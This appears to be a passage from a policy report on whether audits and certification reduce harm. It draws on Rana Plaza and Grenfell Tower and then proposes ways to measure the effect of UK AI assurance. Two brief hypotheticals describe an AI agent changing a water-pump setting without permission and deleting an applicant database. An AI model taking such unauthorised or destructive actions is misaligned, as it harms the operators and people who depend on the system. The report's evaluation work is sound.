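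### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working for foreign buyers had visited factories in the building, but they checked working conditions, not whether the building was structurally safe.

Foreign clothing companies then set up two inspection schemes. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a legally binding agreement with trade unions, and the unions helped govern it. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a coalition of North American companies including Walmart and Target, did not give unions the same control. Under both schemes, engineers inspected factories for dangers such as weak columns and locked exits. A factory that refused to make repairs could lose its customers.

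The best experiment concerns a smaller part of the Alliance's work. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 companies in the Alliance that had promised to enforce the law on their suppliers. In the experiment, which lasted nearly a year, the Alliance enforced the law at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories and left the other half as a comparison.

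Enforcement made factories much more likely to comply. Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* reports that this led to a small but statistically significant improvement in safety indicators. Columbia Business School's *Improving workplace safety* reports no detectable loss of efficiency. The safety improvements were largest at factories that already had good management. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

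Factories in a study of legal compliance may misreport whether they obey the law. Boudreau (2024), in *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"*, points out that this would distort the result only if enforcement changed how truthful the factories were. If factories with and without enforcement exaggerated equally, the difference between them would still be informative. But factories facing enforcement had more reason to exaggerate, so it helps that some of the safety measurements did not depend on what managers or workers said.

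The experiment also measured signs of safety, such as the condition of the factory, rather than deaths. It did not test the building inspections, which were the main purpose of both schemes. The inspections are much harder to evaluate because disasters are rare. If a collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza happened once in 20 years on average, there would be a 60% chance of a decade without one even if the schemes had achieved nothing (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60).

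Boudreau's results suggest that a consortium can make firms follow a rule without a government inspector, at least if its members are the firms' customers. The UK's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium lacks this influence because its core members mostly do not buy the systems that assessors examine. In Bangladesh, the clothing companies could enforce the law only on their own suppliers. According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, the country also needs a government that can enforce the law across the whole industry.

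### The certificates behind Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread mainly through cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body accredited by UKAS, had certified the panels. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines what went wrong with these checks.

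The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels as flat sheets. Builders could rivet them to a wall or have them folded into boxes called cassettes. Arconic had both forms tested in 2004, and the cassettes performed far worse. The fire certificates it gave the BBA covered only the riveted form, but the BBA's own certificate, issued in 2008, did not clearly distinguish the two forms. In 2014 Arconic sent that certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower, where the panels were installed as cassettes.

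The BBA had also let Arconic negotiate the certificate's wording. The certificate did not warn that the panels were unsuitable for buildings over 18 metres high, and it had a picture of a tall building on the front. The BBA reviewed the certificate between 2013 and 2015 and left it in force, even though Arconic did not answer the BBA's requests for information. In 2014 the BBA learned of a very serious misstatement about fire in its certificate for Kingspan's K15 insulation and did not tell UKAS.

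UKAS was supposed to catch such failures. Its policy was to assess each category of product certified by the BBA at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the cladding category only once, in 2009. It was also meant to watch the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing laboratory, carry out a large-scale fire test at least every four years, but its records for the same nine years show that it watched only one, in 2016. When UKAS assessed the BBA, it tended to check general paperwork rather than whether the technical judgements were right.

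UKAS was lenient even after the fire. It visited the BBA in July 2017 and required only two changes to the Arconic certificate, both of which the BBA had already planned. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012. The assessors reported that appropriate test data supported the certificate, without noticing that none of the fire certificates covered cassettes. In 2021 one of UKAS's own experts wrote a critical report on BRE. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced the report with a milder version without consulting the expert, then withdrew the milder version too.

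BMTA's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report learnings for the TIC sector* (2024), a summary by a trade body for testing firms, notes how much UKAS relied on accredited organisations to report their own weaknesses. This reliance explains how several layers of checking could add so little. If three independent checkers each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If the second and third only confirm that the first has completed its paperwork, the chance is still 20%.

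Better certification might not have been enough. Cuffe reports in *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* that the inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers for much of what happened. Arconic denies misleading anyone. The government also let builders rely on a fire rating called Class 0, which comes from small-scale tests, long after officials had evidence that it was inadequate for composite panels. An honest certificate that a panel met Class 0 could still have given a false impression of how the panel would behave on a tower.

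The failures at Grenfell show that accreditation by UKAS is not enough to make a certificate reliable. They do not show how often certificates for building products are wrong, because the inquiry concentrated on products connected with a disaster. UKAS now accredits the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so its changes since the fire also matter for AI. It accepted that its systems needed to improve, told the inquiry it had changed several procedures, and rewrote its contracts to let it disclose fraud and risks to people's safety. Outsiders could test these changes by checking how often UKAS now watches certifiers at work and how it responds when certifiers dispute its findings.

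### Reform since the inquiry

The inquiry objected to the whole arrangement, in which accreditation was voluntary and UKAS could do no more than suspend or withdraw it. It recommended that a new construction regulator certify products itself and publish all the supporting test results with each certificate. It also recommended that manufacturers give the regulator each product's full testing history, which would stop them from submitting only their best tests.

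The government decided against having the regulator certify construction products because it thought this would create a new conflict of interest, with one body both issuing certificates and overseeing the system. It plans to keep private certification bodies and supervise them more strictly. They would all need a licence from the national regulator under the housing ministry's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (MHCLG, 2026), according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime*. The government would also develop public testing facilities.

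Nine years after the fire, the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) counted only 9 of the 28 recommendations about the construction industry as complete. Those on certificates and test results were still in progress. The government has since published its response to the consultation on the white paper, but several of the reforms need a new law. Gowling WLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper published* lists the new offences and the public testing among the measures that must wait for time in Parliament. Tresham, a lawyer at the same firm, does not expect the single regulator before 2028.

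If the licences are introduced, a regulator with legal powers will oversee certifiers of building products. UKAS will still be the only body overseeing certifiers of AI management systems, and only those that choose to seek accreditation.

### What the more successful schemes had in common

| Scheme | Who chose or paid the checker | What the checker examined | What a failure could cost | Evidence on harm |
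|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | The company | Quality management | The certificate | Slightly fewer injuries, possibly through selection |
| OHSAS 18001 | The company | Safety management | The certificate | Fewer injuries, partly through selection |
| Cyber Essentials | The organisation | Its answers, plus a sample of computers at the higher level | The certificate | Far fewer insurance claims, but the scheme's share is unknown |
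| California inspections | The state | The workplace | Fines and orders to fix hazards | About 9% fewer injuries |
| Safety committees in Bangladesh | The factories' customers | Whether the committees existed and worked | Lost orders | Small improvement in safety indicators |
| BBA certificates | The manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer's evidence | The certificate | Serious failures before Grenfell |

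The most convincing effects came from schemes in which someone other than the inspected firm controlled the checking and could punish the firm. The Gujarat experiment also fit this pattern, with more honest pollution audits going to a regulator that could close plants. But these schemes were also better studied, because regulators and groups of customers can choose at random whom to inspect, which a certification body cannot do. Some voluntary certificates may therefore work nearly as well, even if no one can prove it.

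OHSAS 18001 is the main reason to think so. Companies chose and paid their own certifiers, and the worst penalty was losing the certificate, yet injuries appear to have fallen. Perhaps these employers already wanted fewer injuries, which lost them money and working time, and the standard helped them achieve this. A voluntary scheme can work through advice and organisation when the company bears much of the harm itself, but it is less likely to work when other people bear it, as at Grenfell Tower, where the residents had no contract with Arconic or the BBA.

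Physical checks also seem to matter. A Californian inspector could see an unguarded machine, whereas UKAS mostly read records of tests it had not watched. The RAF's Nimrod safety case failed in a similar way when an adviser approved reports without reading them. But nobody has randomly assigned workplaces to either physical inspection or document review, so the benefit of seeing the workplace is a reasonable inference rather than a measured effect.

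Every scheme with good evidence had an outcome that someone could measure, such as compensation claims for injuries or smoke from chimneys. These measurements help researchers, and they also let the people running a scheme find out that it isn't working and change it. UKAS instead counted visits and corrective actions, and it did not always meet its targets for those.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

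AI systems change faster than workplaces. A guard fitted to a machine usually stays there, which may be why one inspection could keep preventing injuries for five years. The developer of a CV-screening tool might update its model every month. If each update had a 2% chance of undoing a correction, the correction would have only a 30% chance of surviving five years (0.98⁶⁰ = 0.30), so yearly inspections would be too infrequent.

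Inspectors could enforce rules on AI hiring without agreed limits on bias. California's inspectors enforced specific rules about equipment and training without having to decide how many injuries were acceptable, and Cyber Essentials similarly checks whether an organisation has five particular controls. An AI inspector could check that an employer records the pass rates for men and women, keeps the tested version in use and has someone review a sample of low scorers. Choosing the right rules is a larger problem. Safety inspectors have long experience of which precautions prevent injuries, but nobody has shown which precautions by an employer make AI hiring fairer. If the rules required the wrong ones, even perfect enforcement would not make hiring fairer.

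Harm from AI is often spread thinly over many people who do not know about it. A worker who loses a finger can claim compensation, which may raise the employer's insurance premiums. Rejected job applicants can seldom claim compensation, and they cannot form a safety committee like those Boudreau studied, because they have never met. A voluntary certificate for a hiring tool may therefore achieve less than OHSAS 18001 did, and sanctions from a regulator or a large customer would matter more.

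In other respects AI should be easier to check. Builders avoided large-scale fire tests partly because they were expensive, and each test destroyed the wall being tested. An assessor can run thousands of CVs through a tool overnight and repeat the test the following week. A developer can also correct a fault for all its customers with one update, whereas Californian inspectors had to visit workplaces one at a time.

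These advantages depend on the assessor testing the system that people use. Siderise, which made the cavity barriers at Grenfell Tower, had tested similar barriers between concrete lintels, where they worked. On the tower, the barriers had to seal against cladding panels that could warp or fall off in a fire. The inquiry did not find that Siderise had set out to deceive anyone, and thought a competent designer should have seen the problem. Similarly, a CV-screening tool that does well in its developer's laboratory may not do as well in use.

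## How one could measure whether AI assurance reduces harm

Assurance reduces harm only if someone assesses the system that causes the harm, the assessor finds the fault, someone corrects it, and the correction works. Multiplying the success rates of these four steps gives a rough estimate of the share of harm averted, so researchers would need to collect those four rates.

### The chain as a product

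Suppose the CV-screening tools in use in Britain make 10,000 harmful errors a year, such as rejecting a well-qualified applicant. The harm that assurance averts is:

total harm × share arising in assured systems × chance that an assessor finds the fault × chance that someone corrects it × share of the harm that the correction removes

| Step | Illustrative value | Errors remaining in the calculation |
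|---|---|---|
| All harmful errors | | 10,000 |
| The error arises in an assured system | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| The assessor finds the fault behind it | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Someone corrects the fault | 0.6 | 600 |
| The correction removes the harm | 0.7 | 420 |

With these invented inputs, assurance averts 420 errors, or 4.2% of the total. Nobody has published measured values for British hiring tools. The example shows how modest losses at each step leave a small overall effect, even though the assessors find half the faults and most of those get corrected.

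Within the assured systems, errors fall by 21% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). The overall reduction is low mostly because 8,000 errors occur in tools that no assessor examined. Perfect detection would raise the number of errors averted from 420 to 840, while extending assurance to every tool would raise it to 2,100 if the quality of the assessors' work stayed the same.

The first value is the share of harm that comes from assured systems. If the worst developers avoid assessment, half the tools could be assured but account for only 9% of the errors, and assurance would then avert 189 errors. The detection rate also has to be weighted by harm. Suppose one fault causes 900 errors and has a 30% chance of being found, while another causes 100 and has a 90% chance. Assessors would find 60% of such faults on average, but the faults they found would account for an average of only 36% of the errors.

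The product leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects an audit may fix its tool beforehand, so the auditor will find nothing to report. Counting only corrected faults would miss this benefit, so researchers also need to measure the total effect on harm directly.

Evaluators can't assume that assurance reduces harm just because an organisation has good procedures. Kim and colleagues base their assurance framework on the widely accepted premise that good design and governance lead to better results, but they acknowledge that testing it rigorously would take long-term studies in several fields.

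### When confidence increases use

The British government also expects assurance to increase the use of AI. If use rises by 5% and the new uses have the same error rate as the existing ones, total errors become (10,000 − 420) × 1.05, or about 10,059. Errors per use have fallen by 4.2%, but the total has risen slightly. With these inputs, total errors rise if use grows by more than about 4.4%.

Whether people are worse off depends on what the extra AI decisions replaced. Suppose the tools originally made a million decisions a year, and the 5% increase adds 50,000. At the new rate of 9.58 errors per 1,000, the added decisions produce 479 errors. If recruiters would have made 600 errors on the same CVs, the switch to AI prevented 121. An evaluation should therefore report errors per decision, total errors, and the error rate of the people or software that the tool replaced.

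### Missing outcome data

To measure whether assurance reduces harm, researchers need to know which systems have had which kind of assurance, how many decisions each system makes, and how many of those decisions harm someone. They also need to link these three sets of records. In the UK, developers, deployers and assessors mostly keep the records of assurance and decisions in private files, and often nobody has collected the records of harm.

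An employer could estimate how many good applicants its CV-screening tool rejected by asking experienced recruiters to review a random sample of the rejections. The sample would be mixed with CVs that the tool had passed, so that the recruiters could not guess its decisions. If they judged 20 of 400 rejections to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about two percentage points, or roughly 300 to 700 mistakes for an employer that rejected 10,000 applicants. Reviewing the 400 rejections would take about 67 hours at ten minutes a CV.

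Recruiters have their own biases, so this measures disagreement with careful human judgement, not with the truth. It would still be much better than counting complaints.

### Incident reporting in the UK

UK law imposes no general duty to report harm caused by AI. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called this a critical gap. It argued that incident reports would help the government monitor harm from AI systems in use, coordinate its response to major incidents, investigate their causes and notice early signs of larger harms. It warned that without such reports officials would be unaware of incidents such as discrimination by highly capable models.

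Some narrower reporting duties exist. Medical device makers must report serious incidents to the medicines regulator, and an employer whose recruitment software leaks CVs may have to tell the data protection regulator. Neither duty would normally lead to a report that the software had rejected a qualified woman.

The closest thing to a new reporting system is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in early December 2026. Operators of essential services currently have to report an incident only if it significantly disrupts the service. The Bill would also make them report incidents capable of having a significant impact, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification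 rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre would get the reports at the same time as the regulator. *Incident reporting*, a government page about the Bill, criticises the current arrangement, under which the Centre is informed only after the regulator.

These provisions concern cyber security in general. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed an amendment on machine learning (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have required reports to state whether an incident involved a kind of failure not previously seen in that sector, even if someone had prevented the damage.

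On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to identify and report near misses under the Bill, and how to learn from AI incidents. An example of a near miss would be an operator stopping an AI agent at a water company from changing a pump setting without permission. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from the same day, says the government would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to do the reporting.

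A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith, a critic of the clause, says the law could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. She also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny.

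Narayan also announced work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. According to the press release, such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Planning the response would not by itself produce a count of incidents.

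Even if Parliament accepted all of this, the reports would mostly concern security and loss of control in essential services. They could help evaluate the assurance of an AI agent at a power station, but an employer would still have no duty to report that its hiring tool was unfair.

Comparing organisations by their incident reports can also mislead, because some report a larger share of their incidents than others. Suppose 100 assured firms have 80 incidents and report 60% of them, while 100 other firms have 100 incidents and report 30%. The assured firms will file 48 reports and the others 30, so assurance will seem to have made things worse. This problem is worse for near misses, because a firm with good monitoring will notice many that a careless firm never sees. Reports help researchers find out what goes wrong, but to measure incident rates they should look for incidents in the same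 way at every firm.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars provide an example of a better outcome measure. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

Waymo can calculate such a figure because its cars record every mile, injury crashes are hard to overlook, and human drivers' crash rate can serve as a comparison. The two rates must come from similar roads and conditions, since a mile on a quiet street is safer than one in heavy traffic. But other researchers can dispute how well the conditions match and recalculate the result.

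The 82% figure compares driverless cars with human drivers, and is not evidence that assurance prevented any crashes. To test that, researchers would have to compare fleets that had been through different kinds of assurance, or the same fleet with and without assurance. Britain could require companies to report miles and injuries in a standard form from the day it starts authorising self-driving vehicles.

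For a CV-screening tool, the equivalent of crashes per mile is wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants. For a benefit-fraud model, it could be days of wrongly delayed payment per 1,000 legitimate claims. Both are harder to count than crashes, but they measure harm more directly than the number of audits sold does.

### Study designs that would work

The simplest convincing study would choose organisations for audit at random. A regulator could list 400 employers that use AI hiring tools, audit 200 of them, and have independent reviewers estimate wrongful rejections at all 400 a year later. The regulator should compare all 200 selected employers, including any that refused to make changes, with the other 200. Dropping those that refused would bring back the selection bias that random choice had removed.

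Many employers rent their tools from the same developers. If an audit at one employer led a developer to correct its software, employers in the comparison group that use the same software would get the correction too, and the study would underestimate the benefit of audits. Choosing developers at random instead of employers would avoid this, but there are far fewer of them. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what to do if they found serious discrimination at an employer in the comparison group, since staying silent about it for a year would be hard to justify.

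Public bodies could introduce assurance in stages. If the government wanted 60 of them to have their AI tools independently assessed, it could divide them at random into four groups of 15 and start a new group every six months. Every body would eventually take part, and those still waiting would serve as a comparison group. As in the study of California's safety inspections, researchers would subtract any improvement among the waiting bodies from the improvement in the first group. This matters because suppliers often release better models during a study, which could reduce harm even without assurance.

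Private companies are harder to assign to assurance at random, but the government could offer a random half of them a subsidy for it. Suppose 40% of the companies with an offer obtain assurance, compared with 10% of those without one. If companies with an offer average 9.4 harmful errors per 1,000 decisions and the others average 10, the offer reduced errors by 0.6 per 1,000. Only 30% of companies obtained assurance because of the offer, so assurance reduced errors at those companies by 0.6 / 0.3, or 2 per 1,000 decisions.

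This calculation assumes that the offer affected errors only by persuading companies to obtain assurance. The result applies only to companies that a subsidy can persuade, which may not include the worst ones. If the offer changes the behaviour of only 30% of companies, the researchers need about 11 times as many companies (1 / 0.3²) as they would if every company followed its assignment.

Researchers could test assessors by planting faults in AI systems. They could take a copy of a CV-screening tool, alter it to mark down graduates of one women's college, and have a cooperating client commission an audit of it. They would also send some assessors an unaltered copy, because an assessor that reports faults everywhere would otherwise get a perfect score. This would measure the second step in the chain, whether assessors find faults, for a few faults at a modest cost. But planted faults may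 be easier to find than real ones, and the test would not show whether a client acts on the report.

Two independent audits of the same real system can also be used to estimate how many faults both missed. If one firm finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The firms found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It works only if the firms search independently and each is equally likely to find every fault. Two firms with the same training will probably overlook the same faults, which would make the true total higher than the estimate.

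### How many firms a study needs

Serious incidents make a poor outcome because they are rare. Suppose 2% of firms have one each year, and assurance reduces that to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of firms needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985] / (0.02 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

The study would need about 21,600 firms in total to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, and that reduction of a quarter is a large effect. If assurance reduced incidents by 9%, the amount by which random safety inspections reduced injuries in California, the study would need roughly 182,000 firms in total. A trial with 200 firms could easily find no difference even if assurance worked well.

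The error rate per decision is a better outcome to measure because each firm contributes hundreds of decisions. If every decision were independent, detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1.5% would take 10,800 decisions in each group, which a few large employers could supply. But decisions made by the same tool tend to go wrong together, so 500 decisions from one firm provide less information than one decision from each of 500 firms.

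Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions from each firm and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 500 decisions per firm and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is about 6, so the study needs about 65,000 decisions from 130 firms in each group. With a correlation of 0.05, it needs 560 firms in each group. Researchers would need a small pilot to find out which correlation is realistic, but either number of firms is far more manageable than 10,800.

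A drawback of measuring ordinary errors is that they may not predict serious ones. An audit could reduce the number of CVs an AI agent misreads without making the agent any less likely to delete the applicant database.

### Gaming the measure

People who know which number they will be judged on may improve that number without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, an employer that wanted to record fewer wrongful rejections could lower its screening tool's cut-off score and pass more applicants to recruiters who never open their CVs. The tool would reject fewer applicants, but the number who got an interview would not rise.

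The risk of gaming is a good reason to choose outcomes carefully. The researchers could count interviews and job offers as well as the tool's decisions, and have their own reviewers check a random sample of CVs. They could also withhold individual firms' results from regulators and customers, except in cases of serious harm, so that a firm would gain little by cheating. Gaming will be worse if the government later turns the same measure into a target. Even then, improving an imperfect measure of errors without helping anyone is harder than adding to a count of certificates.

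### Harm that never happened

Researchers can estimate how much harm assurance prevents without identifying the people it protected. Medical researchers can't say which vaccinated people would otherwise have fallen ill, but they can estimate how many from the illnesses in a comparison group. Similarly, no applicant can know that she got an interview because an auditor found a fault in a hiring tool the year before, but if tools were chosen for audit at random, researchers could estimate the harm prevented by comparing audited tools with unaudited ones.

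The objection is much stronger for disasters. If assurance prevents one catastrophic failure every 20 years, no feasible trial will detect the effect. Evaluators would have to rely on near misses, seeded faults and simulations, and argue that better results on these measures make a disaster less likely. That argument could be wrong, so they should not present better results as a measured reduction in harm.

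### Plans for an evaluation

Neither the Consortium, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) nor the government appears to have committed to measuring whether AI assurance reduces harm. None of the Consortium's five planned outputs is an evaluation of how the systems affect people.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL)'s Centre for AI Measurement has the most relevant expertise, and the better tests it hopes to develop would help researchers measure outcomes. But DSIT's contract notice doesn't include a comparison of harm with and without assurance, and neither do the three programme areas NPL described for the Centre before the launch in November.

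A project led by Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute comes closer to measuring whether assurance reduces harm. His team is building a "proving ground" where developers, operators and regulators can test AI against measurable outcomes, starting with air traffic control. The team could use it to test assurance itself by having assessors examine half of a set of faulty systems, letting the developers respond to their reports, and then comparing how the assessed and unassessed systems perform in simulation.

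When the government evaluated the Cyber Essentials certification scheme in 2024, it could no longer choose at random who joined. The Consortium can still do this with its planned register of assessors. If more assessors apply than it can examine in the first year, it could draw lots for the order of examination, then send seeded audits to those it has admitted and those still waiting.
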